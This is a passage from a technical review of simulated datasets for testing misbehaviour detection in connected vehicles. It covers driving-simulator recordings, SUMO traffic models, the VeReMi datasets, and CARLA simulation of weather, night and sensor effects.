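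Boddupalli and colleagues kept the driving "typical" for each condition, neither too aggressive nor too conservative. They note that the trained model reflects this choice, and that training data should match the driving a vehicle will meet on the road.

One argument for this approach is that, in a small group, a single reckless student could greatly widen the range of driving the model learns as normal, particularly if that student supplied the only drive in some condition. A narrower range also makes false messages easier to spot.

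Connected cars will have to follow aggressive and timid drivers as well as typical ones. If the recordings include only typical drivers, the defence may raise an alarm whenever an honest driver ahead brakes late or accelerates hard. The published false-alarm rate won't reflect this, because the test data come from the same typical drives. Suppose false alarms affect 1% of messages behind typical drivers and 20% behind aggressive ones, who make up one driver in ten. The rate on the road would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times the rate measured in the test.

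RECAP may also fail if the driver ahead suddenly brakes hard during an attack. When the leading vehicle's reported position, speed and acceleration disagree, RECAP has to identify which of them is false. If its record of earlier anomalies doesn't settle this, it accepts the input whose implied acceleration has changed by about as much as it did in the previous step. The designers checked on their simulated data that acceleration changes evenly enough for this to work. But during sudden braking, the true inputs show an abrupt change while a false input that reports steady driving looks smooth, so RECAP could accept the false one. Recordings of moderate drivers contain few such moments, so the designers' check was unlikely to expose the problem.

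The instruction to obey speed limits narrows the data further, because many people in real traffic speed. Gkyrtis and colleagues found that students who complied with limits also held their lane position more consistently, so compliance seems to go with steadier driving in general.

It is also unclear how the researchers kept the driving typical. They may have relied on instructions, chosen calm drivers, or deleted drives that looked wrong. Deletion is the most worrying because someone then decides by eye what counts as normal before the model receives the data. A safer approach is to deliberately record cautious and aggressive drivers, label their drives, and use those drives at least for testing.

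### Motion, grip and surrounding traffic

Some simulators move the cab so that the driver feels braking and bends, while others have a fixed base. Realtime Technologies offers an optional motion system for the RDS-1000, and the DRIVE Lab in Kentucky has one, with a shaker under the seat. The model name therefore doesn't show whether the Florida students felt any motion, and the papers don't mention it.

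Whether the simulator's base moves matters more for RACCON than for a study of lane keeping, because RACCON's data consist of acceleration and braking. On a fixed base, a driver has to judge braking from the picture and sound alone, and may brake later or harder than in a real car.

Even a large motion system can't reproduce long braking by sliding the cab alone. *Lane departure on combined curves* describes a simulator at Tongji University in Shanghai that can slide a complete car cab over an area of 20 by 5 m. At a braking rate of 2 m/s², it would run out of track after about 4.5 s, while stopping from 25 m/s at that rate takes 12.5 s. Simulators therefore tilt the cab forward so that gravity pushes the driver towards the wheel. Simulating 2 m/s² takes a tilt of about 12 degrees, which has to build up slowly enough that the driver doesn't notice the rotation.

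Experts disagree about how much realism is worth paying for. *A systematic review of abnormal behaviour detection and analysis in driving simulators* (2025) recommends realistic simulators with a wide range of movement. However, better displays have not always led to better driving, and a fixed-base simulator is cheaper and simpler. For recording braking, money is probably better spent on motion than on displays.

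Grip is a similar problem. According to *Determinants of self-efficacy of driving behavior among young adults in the UAE*, most simulators can seldom reproduce how the road surface affects a vehicle's behaviour. The RDS1000's scenarios include a grip setting, but neither paper gives its value for snow. If it was too high, students could have braked at 4 m/s² on a snowy road, and the model would learn that such braking is normal on snow.

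The designer also has to decide how the surrounding traffic behaves. In scripted traffic, a car pulls out at the same place for every driver, which makes drivers easy to compare and guarantees some hard braking. However, drivers who repeat the route start to expect the car. In free traffic, vehicles follow general rules and each drive is different, so the data are more varied, but 15 minutes may pass without an emergency. A sensible compromise is free traffic with a few scripted events whose position changes from drive to drive. In their preprint on RACCON, Boddupalli and colleagues mention "ambient traffic" but don't specify which kind.

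### Whether people drive a simulator as they drive a car

*Beyond Basics*, a study of how well a simulator reproduces real vehicle dynamics, defines the two standards researchers use to judge simulators. A simulator has absolute validity if there is no statistical difference between behaviour in it and on the road, and relative validity if a factor has the same influence in both. For example, if alcohol makes people weave more in both settings, the simulator has relative validity for the effect of alcohol, even if everyone weaves more in the simulator than on the road.

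Small studies can meet the standard of absolute validity by accident, although it sounds stricter than relative validity. Suppose 16 people drive the same route in the simulator and on the road, and the difference in speed varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The average difference then has a standard error of 10/√16 = 2.5 km/h. If people really drove 5 km/h faster in the simulator, about half of such studies would find no significant difference and could report absolute validity.

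Of 44 studies that directly compared simulated with on-road driving, about half found absolute or relative validity and a third found neither. The studies used very different simulators and measured different things, so these proportions don't apply to any particular simulator. *Beyond Basics* describes one of the more favourable studies, in which Meuleners and Fraser had 47 licensed drivers follow the same route on the road and in a simulator, and found early support for relative validity.

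For much road safety research, relative validity is enough. An engineer testing whether a new sign slows drivers down needs only the direction and rough size of the effect. A normal-behaviour model also needs accurate absolute values, because it learns actual accelerations and its alarm threshold is a fixed number of metres per second squared. If people brake 20% harder in the simulator in every condition, the simulator has perfect relative validity, but a model trained on its data will still be wrong on the road.

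Simulator errors vary in direction, so a single correction factor won't remove them. In one comparison of a real and a simulated road tunnel, drivers went faster in the simulator, while in another, truck drivers went slower.

Validation studies also rarely measure what RACCON uses, since most report speed, lane position or driving errors. *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* tested 24 men after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Weaving, average speed and speed variation were repeatable on the road and in the simulator, and lack of sleep affected driving in both. This suggests that a simulator can record a person's driving consistently, but it doesn't show that the person brakes equally hard in both settings.

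Leonardo, Dickerson and Wu compared night driving on the road and in a simulator. They tracked the eyes of 17 younger and 16 older adults, who drove both their own cars and the simulator. In each setting, they passed three pedestrians who were looking at their phones and about to cross. Drivers looked at the pedestrians about as often and for about as long in both settings, but first noticed them sooner on the road. If drivers notice hazards later in a simulator, they may also brake later and harder there, though the study did not test this. That would distort the data that RACCON learns from.

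Comparisons in bad weather are harder because researchers have to wait for the weather and then send volunteers out in it. Much of the evidence comes from simulators alone. Rosey, Aillerie and colleagues had 33 people drive on simulated rural roads and motorways in clear weather and in fog with visibility of 60 m and 30 m. People drove more slowly in thicker fog, as drivers in Idaho did on a real road. But in a simpler simulator, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found that people drove faster in thicker fog because the scene seemed to move more slowly. The result may therefore depend on how the simulator draws the fog, and the same could be true of snow.

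Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so people may take risks that they would avoid on a real icy road. They also know they are being recorded, which may make them more careful. Gkyrtis and colleagues tried to make the setting feel more natural by having two other participants in the room during each drive. It is hard to tell whether the students drove more naturally as a result or changed their driving because others were watching.

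Simulators also make some people ill, with symptoms such as dizziness, headache, nausea and drowsiness that usually appear after long exposure. Drivers over 70 are more susceptible, so a study loses many of its older participants when sick drivers drop out. Those who carry on may brake and steer more gently to avoid feeling worse. The Tongji simulator met its acceptance standard, which required at least 75% of participants to be free of sickness. The standard also required participants to stop within 2 m of a line. CACC's minimum gap is 1 m, so this is a poor test of accuracy at the distances that matter in close following.

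### What the documentation should state

A dataset's documentation should let a stranger judge whose driving a model has learned and under what circumstances. Gkyrtis and colleagues show that this takes only a page or two:

| Item | RACCON and RECAP | Gkyrtis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | no figure | 30 |
| Who they were | university students | civil engineering students aged 18 to 24 |
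| Driving experience | no information | questionnaire on years of driving, types of road, fines and crashes |
| Who drove which condition | no information | everyone drove all four |
| Practice | no information | 5 to 6 minutes, and first minute of each drive discarded |
| Speed limits | drivers told to obey them, no values | 70 km/h rural, 120 km/h highway |
| Traffic | present, no density | same density for every driver |
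| Road grip | preset, no values | dry roads only |

Because the motion of RACCON's following vehicle is calculated, the documentation also needs to describe how. The paper gives the CACC formula and its constants, but a reader would still need to know the response lag, any sensor noise, how often messages arrive, which signal supplies the transmitted acceleration, and what happens at a lane change. The documentation should also list any drives the researchers left out and why.

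Boddupalli and colleagues write that RACCON's simulation data are public on the project's website. Users could recover some of the missing facts from the files, such as the hardest braking in snow or how the first minute differs from the rest, but they cannot tell who was driving unless the files identify the drivers. An anonymous driver number on every recording would solve this and let others test the defence on drivers who are not in its training data.

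## Generating messages with traffic and network models

RACCON's recordings contain a human driver but no simulated radio. Researchers who need messages from hundreds of vehicles at once leave out the human driver and combine a traffic model with a network simulator.

### The usual chain of programs

The traffic model is usually SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a free program from the German Aerospace Center. It moves each vehicle through a road network in short time steps, using rules for car following, lane changing, junctions and route choice. The network simulator is usually OMNeT++ or ns-3. Both advance from one radio event to the next, such as a message leaving one car or reaching another. A coupling framework keeps the traffic and network programs at the same simulated time. Veins couples SUMO with OMNeT++, and Eclipse MOSAIC can couple SUMO with several network simulators. VaN3Twin,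 which Gaber and colleagues extended, couples SUMO with ns-3.

A status message passes through these programs as follows:

1. SUMO moves every vehicle forward by one step, for example 0.1 s.
2. The coupling framework reads the new positions and moves a matching radio for each vehicle in the network simulator.
3. When a vehicle's next message is due, its radio sends the vehicle's position and speed.
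4. For every other radio nearby, the network simulator calculates how strong the signal is after distance, reflections, buildings and other transmissions have weakened or disturbed it, and works out whether the message arrives.
5. Each vehicle that receives the message adds a line to its own log.

These logs make up the dataset. In the first VeReMi dataset, which van der Heijden and colleagues published in 2018, a line records the arrival time, the claimed sending time, the sender, its position and speed, and the signal strength. A separate file records each sender's true position and speed, so a user can tell which messages were false.

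The number of log lines grows much faster than the number of vehicles, because each additional car both sends and receives messages. VeReMi's quiet runs had about 38 vehicles and its busiest runs about 500, or 13 times as many. The busiest runs logged 133 times as many received messages, 37 million compared with 278,000. They account for 95% of all lines, so a model trained on the pooled logs learns mostly from rush-hour traffic.

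Simulating 100 s of heavy traffic took van der Heijden and colleagues a few hours, much of it spent calculating how radio signals bounce off the ground and buildings. Such long run times are a good reason to publish logs that others can reuse.

Vehicles in the 2018 dataset and in Gaber and colleagues' data send one message a second. At 25 m/s, a car travels 25 m between messages, while CACC's following gap at that speed is 14.75 m. The 2018 logs also omit acceleration, the value CACC needs from the radio. Such data are suitable for testing collision warnings and checks on claimed positions, but could not have been used to train RACCON.

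### How a simulated driver follows the car ahead

SUMO's default car-following rule comes from the physicist Stefan Krauß. Its central idea is that a driver never goes faster than a speed from which they could still stop safely if the leading vehicle braked. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give a simplified form of that safe speed:

vsafe = vL + (g − vL · T) / ((v + vL)/(2b) + T)

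Here vL is the leading vehicle's speed, v the following vehicle's speed, g the gap between them beyond a minimum gap, T the driver's time headway and b the normal braking rate. At each step, the simulated driver picks the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the highest speed the car can reach in that step, and the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The model then subtracts a random amount from that speed to represent imperfect driving. SUMO's current code calculates braking distances in discrete steps, which gives slightly different results.

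The rule has seven parameters. Most of the default values for a passenger car are in SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*:

| Parameter | Default |
|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² |
| Normal braking, b | 4.5 m/s² |
| Time headway, T | 1.0 s |
| Driver imperfection (0 is perfect) | 0.5 |
| Desired speed | speed limit times a personal factor, average 1, standard deviation 0.1 |
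| Vehicle length | 5 m |
| Minimum gap | 2.5 m |

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s. The following car can hold its speed when g = 25 × 1.0 = 25 m, so the bumper-to-bumper distance is 27.5 m. If the leading car then slows to 20 m/s before the gap has changed, the safe speed becomes 20 + 5/(45/9 + 1) = 20.8 m/s. With a time step of 1 s, the following car brakes at 4.2 m/s², just within its normal braking limit.

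The random term reduces the car's acceleration by between 0 and 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 m/s², and by default SUMO draws a new value at every step. With steps of 0.1 s, a simulated car's acceleration can jump by more than 1 m/s² ten times a second. Wagner (2026) objects in *Driver Models in SUMO and Elsewhere* that vehicles are too heavy to change their acceleration within milliseconds. A normal-behaviour model trained on such data would learn the jumps as ordinary driving and might then miss an attacker whose reported acceleration jumps in the same way. SUMO's sigmaStep setting lets the user redraw the value once a second instead.

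### Default drivers and measured drivers

Whether SUMO's default headway is realistic depends on where the measurements come from. In German data from 2012, Wagner found that drivers preferred a distance of about 3 m plus 0.95 s of travel, which is 22 m at 20 m/s. SUMO's defaults give 22.5 m. *Radar-Based Evaluation of Car-Following Behavior and Fuel Consumption Across Vehicle Categories* (Al Abdraboh and Bittle, 2026) reports roadside radar measurements of 2,351 pairs of vehicles on a main road with traffic lights in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. The median of the shortest headway in each pair, measured from front to front, was about 2.0 s for cars and 2.65 s for heavy trucks. At 20 m/s, 2.0 s leaves a gap of about 35 m behind a 5 m car. Some of the Alabama drivers were probably in no hurry to close up, but traffic simulated there with the defaults would still follow too closely.

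The defaults do worse at reproducing variation in driving. Wagner found that a single driver, recorded for less than three minutes, covered a large part of the range of gaps and speed differences seen across many drivers. SUMO's default rule reproduces that range only if the user gives vehicles different parameters or switches on a component that adds errors to what the simulated driver perceives. *Comparing Measured Driver Behavior Distributions to Results from Car-Following Models using SUMO* (Schrader, Al Abdraboh and Bittle, 2023), a study in the same city as Al Abdraboh and Bittle's, also found that the defaults came close to the average and median driver but did not reproduce the spread.

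Copying measured values into a traffic model doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Schrader and colleagues used radar to measure an average acceleration of 0.89 m/s², about a third of SUMO's default. When they used the measured accelerations as parameters, the simulated traffic became unrealistic and no longer matched the vehicle counts. This is probably because SUMO's parameter is the highest acceleration a driver would choose, not the average.

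A simulation can also match traffic counts while getting drivers' behaviour wrong. Traffic engineers compare a simulated hourly volume M with a counted volume C using the GEH statistic, √(2(M − C)²/(M + C)), and commonly accept a simulation if the result is below 5 at 85% of locations. A simulated volume of 1,100 vehicles against a counted 1,000 gives 3.1, which is within the limit. Schrader and colleagues' default simulation met the limit at 94% of locations, despite the missing spread. A defence against false messages depends on how individual cars brake and accelerate, which this statistic does not measure.

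### The VeReMi datasets from 2018 to 2026

The three VeReMi versions show what researchers found lacking in such data over eight years.

| | VeReMi (2018) | VeReMi Extension (2020) | VeReMi NextGen (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Luxembourg | Luxembourg | Ingolstadt |
| Coupling framework | Veins | Veins, with F2MD | MOSAIC |
| Traffic | 3, 5 and 7 AM | 7–9 AM, 2–4 PM and one full day | 2 AM and 7 AM |
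| Sensor error model | no | yes | yes |
| Driver profiles | one | one | three |
| Attack types | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Share of attackers | 10, 20 or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Signal strength | yes | no | no |
| Labels | yes | no | yes |

Van der Heijden and colleagues wanted a common baseline because research groups had each been running their own simulations and could not compare results. They took a section of LuST, a simulated day of traffic in Luxembourg, and ran it 225 times for 100 s each. The starting hour set the traffic density. Median speed was 30 m/s in the 3 AM runs and 13 m/s in the 5 AM runs. All five attack types falsified only the reported position.

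In *VeReMi Extension*, Kamel, Wolf and colleagues (2020) added errors to the simulated vehicles' sensors. Without such errors, an honest car's reported positions agree perfectly with its reported speed, so a detector can score well by flagging any tiny disagreement, but it would flag nearly every car on a real road. The researchers also added false speeds, delayed messages, flooding and false identities, using F2MD, an extension of Veins for simulating misbehaving vehicles.

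The Extension comes without labels, so users create their own. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, a 2024 paper, describes doing this by comparing every transmitted value with the true one. It lists 19 attack types, while the dataset's own page lists 18. In the labelled version that *VeReMi_Extension* provides, about 59% of 3.2 million rows are normal, although 70% of the vehicles were honest. Flooding attackers probably explain much of the difference, because they send far more messages than other vehicles. Two detectors described as using "VeReMi" may therefore have been trained on different labels and a different selection of attacks.

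Researchers still use the older data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on five VeReMi attack types. These include random speeds and delayed messages, so the data must come from the Extension or something built on it. The Extension simulates a section of Luxembourg that, according to *MistralBSM* (2024), covers 1.61 km² and has a peak density of 67.4 vehicles per km², or about 108 vehicles at once.

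### VeReMi NextGen in detail

Hermann and colleagues replaced the Luxembourg traffic model with InTAS, a newer model of Ingolstadt, and selected areas totalling 10.2 km², with separate ones for training and testing. The dataset covers urban and highway roads, each at 2 AM (low density) and 7 AM (high density). Its drivers are normal, cautious or aggressive, whereas RACCON's recordings contain only "typical" drivers, so it is clearly better for measuring how many false alarms honest but aggressive drivers cause.

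Hermann and colleagues also label every message and include attacks on heading and acceleration, which the two older versions lack. NextGen has fewer attack types than the Extension but covers more of the message's content. It leaves out the signal strength recorded in the 2018 logs, so nobody can use it to test whether a message's signal strength matches the sender's claimed distance.

For each type of road, the 2 AM scenario has 9,000 s of training data and the 7 AM scenario only 375 s, a factor of 24. The validation and test periods differ by the same factor. The purpose is probably to give both scenarios similar numbers of messages. If the number of received messages grows with the square of the number of vehicles, this factor is consistent with roughly five times as many vehicles at 7 AM.

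Scenarios with equal numbers of messages can contain very different amounts of driving. The 7 AM scenario has five times the traffic of the 2 AM scenario but lasts one twenty-fourth as long, so it contains only about a fifth as many vehicle-hours. Its message count is high because many receivers log the same event, such as one car braking. A model that learns normal driving from NextGen therefore gets most of its distinct examples from nearly empty roads, where cars seldom follow one another closely. The dense traffic in NextGen lasts six minutes and 15 seconds, which is too short for a jam to build up and clear.

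In NextGen, the time of day changes only the traffic. SUMO's simulated drivers don't respond to light, so they drive the same at 2 AM as at noon if the road is equally empty. The dataset's documentation lists road type, density, driver profile, sensor errors and changes of the vehicles' temporary identities among its features, but not weather or light. All of NextGen falls into two of RACCON's 24 conditions, highway and urban, both in clear weather by day. RACCON's night data simulates darkness and NextGen's only has less traffic, so passing a test on one doesn't show that a defence would pass on the other.

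### Putting weather into a traffic model

Weather has to be set before the simulation runs because it changes how the vehicles move. Hermann and colleagues add attacks to finished logs, but that method would not work for snow. Their generator is public, so a user could change the five kinds of SUMO setting that matter for weather and run the Ingolstadt traffic again.

**Desired speed** is the best-measured parameter. FHWA found that free-flow speed, the speed drivers choose on an uncrowded motorway, falls to 98% of its dry value when rain begins and to 94% at 16 mm/h. Snow reduces it to 90% at first and then to 85%. In SUMO, the user can lower the average personal speed factor from 1 to 0.94 or 0.85. The factor's spread stays at its default of 0.1 unless the user changes that too.

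**Headway** in bad weather has to be calculated from capacity, which is what researchers have mostly measured. Without the random term, a lane in SUMO carries at most one vehicle every T + (5 + 2.5)/v seconds. At 100 km/h, the defaults give 1.0 + 0.27 = 1.27 s. Reproducing losses of 25% in capacity and 5% in speed, in line with the Virginia study of heavy rain, requires an interval of 1.69 s, so T has to rise to about 1.4 s.

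**Friction** has its own component in SUMO. Weber, Driesch and Schramm (2019), in *Introducing Road Surface Conditions into a Microscopic Traffic Simulation*, gave every lane a friction coefficient µ and reduced drivers' speeds by a formula. In SUMO's current version, a car with the friction component multiplies its maximum speed on the lane by

−0.3491 µ² + 0.8922 µ + 0.4493

The table compares the result with the hardest braking that the same surface allows, µ × 9.81 m/s²:

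| Friction coefficient | Surface | Speed factor | Hardest possible braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | dry | 0.99 | 9.8 m/s² |
| 0.8 | moist or wet | 0.94 | 7.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 | wet or snowy | 0.81 | 4.9 m/s² |
| 0.3 | snowy or icy | 0.69 | 2.9 m/s² |
| 0.2 | icy | 0.61 | 2.0 m/s² |

Weber and colleagues fitted this curve to ranges in published reviews, where rain reduced speeds by up to 25% and snow by 10 to 40%. They note that the ranges are wide partly because darkness and twilight overlap with the weather. The curve gives a 19% speed reduction at a coefficient of 0.5, about three times FHWA's figure for heavy rain. A designer who uses the curve and also slows drivers at night may count some of the effect of darkness twice. Combining the curve with a lower speed factor would count the weather twice.

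To test the component, Weber and colleagues simulated a motorway interchange near Suhl in Germany. They matched the traffic volumes to detector counts from one day in January 2016, then varied the friction. The simulated speeds followed the formula well, which confirms that the program applies it correctly, but they did not compare these speeds with ones measured there on a wet or snowy road. The component also adds a random error to each driver's estimate of friction. The documented default standard deviation of this error is 1, as large as the whole difference between a dry road and no grip, so the user should set it by hand.

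**Braking** is a separate setting, and the friction component's documentation describes no change to it. According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*, a passenger car brakes at up to 4.5 m/s² normally and up to 9 m/s² in an emergency. Unless the user lowers both values, cars on simulated ice drive slowly but stop as if on dry asphalt. The friction coefficient determines the physical limits on braking, but not how gently drivers choose to brake on snow. The closest thing to a calibration is Sterzin's 2004 work, which adjusted a traffic model to bad-weather measurements.

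Lowering the braking limit does not make simulated drivers leave larger gaps either. In the Krauß rule, the steady following gap is vL · T, whatever the value of b, so cars on ice would follow as closely as on a dry road unless the user also raises T.

Rain barely weakens 5.9 GHz signals, so the simulated radio loss hardly needs adjusting for it. Buildings have a much larger effect, and the 2018 VeReMi runs used Veins' default settings for them, so signals may carry better or worse in a real city than in the simulation.

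Of the five, only desired speed has factors that come directly from measured traffic, and those come from motorways, so a designer simulating a snowy city street has to extrapolate.

### Vehicles that react to messages

In all three VeReMi datasets, vehicles log the false messages they receive but do not change how they drive. Van der Heijden and colleagues state that their dataset can test detection but not a response such as increasing the following distance. The datasets therefore cannot fully test a defence like RACCON, which also chooses a new acceleration after an alarm.

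Gaber and colleagues simulated 1,870 vehicles for an hour in steps of 0.1 s. The simulation is a closed loop, meaning that the vehicles' reactions change what happens next. In 150 of the vehicles, applications read incoming messages and can change the vehicle's speed in SUMO. The vehicles' next messages report the changed movement, so a false message can affect a driver who never received it.

SUMO's Krauß safety rule is designed to avoid collisions, which Erdmann and Wagner call a "show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. Gaber and colleagues had to disable the safe-speed check while an application was controlling the car. SUMO's built-in ACC and CACC vehicles have a similar limit. By default, they can exceed the Krauß rule's safe speed by no more than 2 m/s. If a tester sends false accelerations to the CACC cars and sees few crashes, the reason may be this limit and not the defence.

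### Compared with a driving simulator

The 225 runs of the first VeReMi dataset add up to 6.25 hours of simulated time, almost the same as RACCON's six hours of recorded driving. RACCON's recordings focus on one driver's car, while the VeReMi runs have between 35 and 519 vehicles at a time. Adding another hour of traffic takes computing time, but no volunteers, car cab or supervision. However, a simulation that takes three hours to compute 100 s of heavy traffic runs about 100 times slower than a real drive.

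The simulated vehicles also interact. A car can cut into a gap and make the car behind it brake, and the disturbance then travels back through the queue. RACCON's calculated following car did not take part in such interactions.

A person in a driving simulator behaves more like a real individual driver than a SUMO driver does. People misjudge gaps, notice brake lights late, lift off the accelerator for no visible reason, and move the pedals smoothly. SUMO's drivers follow a formula with random noise, so the fine detail of their acceleration, which RACCON learns from, is the least trustworthy part of the data.

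If its makers publish the settings, a traffic simulation is easier to reproduce than a driving simulator study. Researchers can publish recordings from a driving simulator, but participants cannot repeat a drive in exactly the same way. Hermann and colleagues supply a Docker container, a package with all the necessary software in the right versions. Versions matter because default settings change. Before SUMO 1.0.0, for example, all simulated drivers by default wanted to travel at exactly the same multiple of the speed limit.

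A researcher could combine the two methods. Al Abdraboh and Bittle replayed the recorded movements of real leading vehicles in SUMO and used the model only for the followers. The researcher could replay RACCON's recordings the same way and simulate message delivery in ns-3 or OMNeT++. The data would then include a human-driven leading vehicle, realistic radio delays and losses, and surrounding cars that react to the student, although the student's recorded driving couldn't react to them.

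### One city and one random seed

LuST supplied the traffic for the first two VeReMi datasets, and Gaber and colleagues' scenario is derived from it through F2MD. Testing a VeReMi-trained detector on Gaber and colleagues' newer data therefore exposes it to new attacks but hardly any new roads. Other simulations cover different cities. Ansari and colleagues built VASP, an add-on to Veins that produces data with any of 68 attacks, and *MisbehaviorX* (Shahriar, 2024) used VASP on a road network of Boston. *A Reproducible UAV-Assisted VANET Dataset Generator for Fragmentation Risk Analysis* (2026) describes AhmST, an Indian dataset that simulates Ahmedabad.

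MisbehaviorX is particularly useful for a normal-behaviour model because it includes 3,000 s of attack-free traffic, with about a million messages from 475 vehicles. The 68 attacks cover only 1,360 s in total, which would be 20 s each if they ran one after another.

Repeating a simulation with different random seeds shows how much its results depend on chance. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random values, so the same seed gives the same run. Van der Heijden and colleagues used five seeds for each combination of settings. But all 75 runs at a given traffic density start at the same hour in the same district, so the dataset repeats three 100-second excerpts of Luxembourg's day with different random values and attackers. Using more seeds would not add new junctions or new kinds of traffic jam.

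Gaber and colleagues used the same seeds and routes in all eleven cases. The attack case and the attack-free case therefore start out the same, which makes it easier to trace a difference between them to the attack. The comparison still rests on a single random sample of traffic. Suppose a simulation has 10 collisions without an attack and 16 with it. If collisions occur independently, the difference of 6 has a standard deviation of about √(10 + 16) = 5.1, so chance could easily explain it. Five seeds with the same averages would give totals of 50 and 80 collisions, a difference of 30 with a standard deviation of 11.4, which is much harder to explain by chance.

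## Simulating cameras and lidar in bad weather and at night

A log of radio messages is enough to test a defence that uses only messages. Other defences also use the car's cameras, lidar or radar, and testing them requires data on what these sensors would have registered when each message arrived. RACCON partly belongs to this group because after an alarm it depends on sensor readings alone.

### Comparing messages with what sensors see

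The simplest check compares one car's status message with what the camera and lidar detect. If the message places the car 50 m ahead in the same lane, the sensors should find a car there. If they detect nothing, this suggests that the message is false, unless fog is hiding a real car.

Vehicles can also share sensor data, a technique called cooperative or collective perception. It helps most with objects that one car can hardly see. *SimBEV2X* (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) compared lidar-based detectors on simulated scenes. For distant objects and those with few lidar points, the detection score was 25.6% when a car used only its own data and 51.7% when it also used data from other vehicles and roadside units.

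When vehicles share sensor data, an attacker among them can insert a car that doesn't exist or erase one that does. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tests a defence that looks for contradictions between vehicles' reports about the same patch of road. The defence works only if at least one honest vehicle can see that patch. The tests used 300 simulated scenes with inserted objects, 300 with erased ones, and data recorded in a mock city. The simulated scenes come from OPV2V, a dataset that contains only clear weather. Fog shortens honest vehicles' view, so the defence would probably miss more attacks in fog than the simulated results suggest.

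### How a simulator produces weather and light

CARLA, a free driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, is the usual tool for rendering driving scenes in bad weather and at night. Because it tracks the position of every object, it can label each frame automatically. It also offers a radar and a V2X sensor, according to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, so one simulated drive can supply both the sensor data and the V2X messages to compare with that data.

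CARLA's code defines 14 weather settings, including cloud, rain, puddles, road wetness, wind, fog density, dust storms and the sun's altitude. It has no setting for snow. Setting the sun's altitude below zero produces night.

The weather settings have no physical units, which makes their labels unreliable. *A Novel MLLM-based Approach for Autonomous Driving in Different Weather Conditions* (2024) uses a precipitation setting of 70 for "heavy rain", but 70 is the border between moderate and heavy on Mehr and colleagues' scale. Its "storm" setting also lowers the sun from 45 to 20 degrees, so a detector may do worse in the storm because of the light rather than the rain.

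How dark the road is depends on artificial lighting as well as the sun's height. Mehr and colleagues' generator switches on street and building lights when the sun sets, and the user can dim the street lamps, turn them all off or break some at random. A tester therefore needs at least two kinds of night, one with street lamps and one without. The generator can also change the time of day or the weather gradually within a scene, for example from day to night or from clear air to dense fog, which supplies the transitions that RACCON's recordings lack.

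### What rain and fog do to cameras and lidar

Darkness mainly affects cameras, because a lidar supplies its own light. Rain, snow and fog affect both. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that light reflected from puddles can confuse camera-based recognition.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) point out in *SCOPE* that rain and fog in CARLA change the camera image but have no effect on the lidar. A simulated car in dense fog can therefore have a nearly useless camera while its lidar works as well as in clear weather. In monoDrive, by contrast, heavier rain weakens the lidar signal, though rain is the only precipitation it supports. CARLA also drops lidar points at random, regardless of distance, and calculates the strength of each return without accounting for the surface's angle or material.

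For their own dataset, Gamerdinger and colleagues recorded clear scenes in CARLA and added the weather afterwards with physical models. Their fog model gives each pixel the colour

I = I₀ · e^(−αd) + S · (1 − e^(−αd))

where I₀ is the pixel's colour in clear air, S is the colour of the sky, d is the distance to the object and α measures how thick the fog is. By a common convention, α is about 3 divided by the visibility. With visibility of 100 m, α is 0.03 per metre. A leading vehicle at CACC's gap of 14.75 m then keeps 64% of its own colour, while one 50 m away keeps only 22%.

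Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so for the same α the share that survives is e^(−2αd). That is 41% at 14.75 m and 5% at 50 m, on top of the normal weakening with distance. Fog therefore impairs checks on distant vehicles much more than checks on the car directly ahead. Droplets also scatter light back to the sensor, which can appear as nearby objects.

Gamerdinger and colleagues simulate rain in lidar data by tracing several slightly diverging rays for every measured point through a simulated volume of drops. If the drops block enough of the beam, the model deletes the point or moves it closer to the sensor. Fog contains too many droplets to trace, so the model changes each point with a probability that depends on the visibility. In camera images, they draw rain streaks whose length depends on the shutter speed, and drops on the windscreen that bend the light passing through them.

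*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) instead adds fog to real lidar recordings. According to the paper, an earlier fog model is limited because it only reproduces measurements from a chamber 30 m long. That length covers the gap between vehicles using CACC, but not the distance needed for a collision warning.

Gamerdinger and colleagues model falling rain, drops on the glass and a wet road, but describe no spray, which is the most important omission for close following. The leading vehicle's tyres throw up water where the following car's sensors point. Spray needs its own model because it depends on the leading vehicle's speed and the water on the road, and it can continue after the rain has stopped. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) cites several spray models.

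Rain affects car radar less. Car radar works at about 77 GHz, where rain weakens signals only a little more than at 60 GHz, so even rain of 50 mm/h weakens the signal by roughly half a decibel over the 30 m to the leading vehicle and back. Tests of how RACCON's fallback copes with rain should therefore simulate radar as well as lidar. Mehr and colleagues' dataset includes radar, but SCOPE does not.

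### Datasets with controlled weather

Several cooperative-perception datasets offer a choice of weather and light. *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) is built around road layouts common in crashes where poor visibility matters. *AirV2X* (2025) adds drones to the vehicles and roadside units. *SV2V-RSim* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer Unreal Engine 5 and puts sensors on every vehicle within 70 m of the main car, about 16 per scene.

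| Dataset | Size | Weather | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adver-City | 110 scenes, 24,087 frames | clear, soft rain, heavy rain, fog, fog with heavy rain, glare | day, night |
| SCOPE | 44 scenarios, 17,600 frames | clear, three strengths each of rain and fog | day, blinding sun, night |
| AirV2X | 6.73 hours | clear, cloudy, fog, rain | day, dusk, night |
| SimBEV2X | 258 scenes, 102,200 frames | random mixtures of cloud, rain and fog | day, dawn or dusk, night |
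| SV2V-RSim | 210 scenes of 30 s | sunny, cloudy, overcast, rain | six times from sunrise to night |

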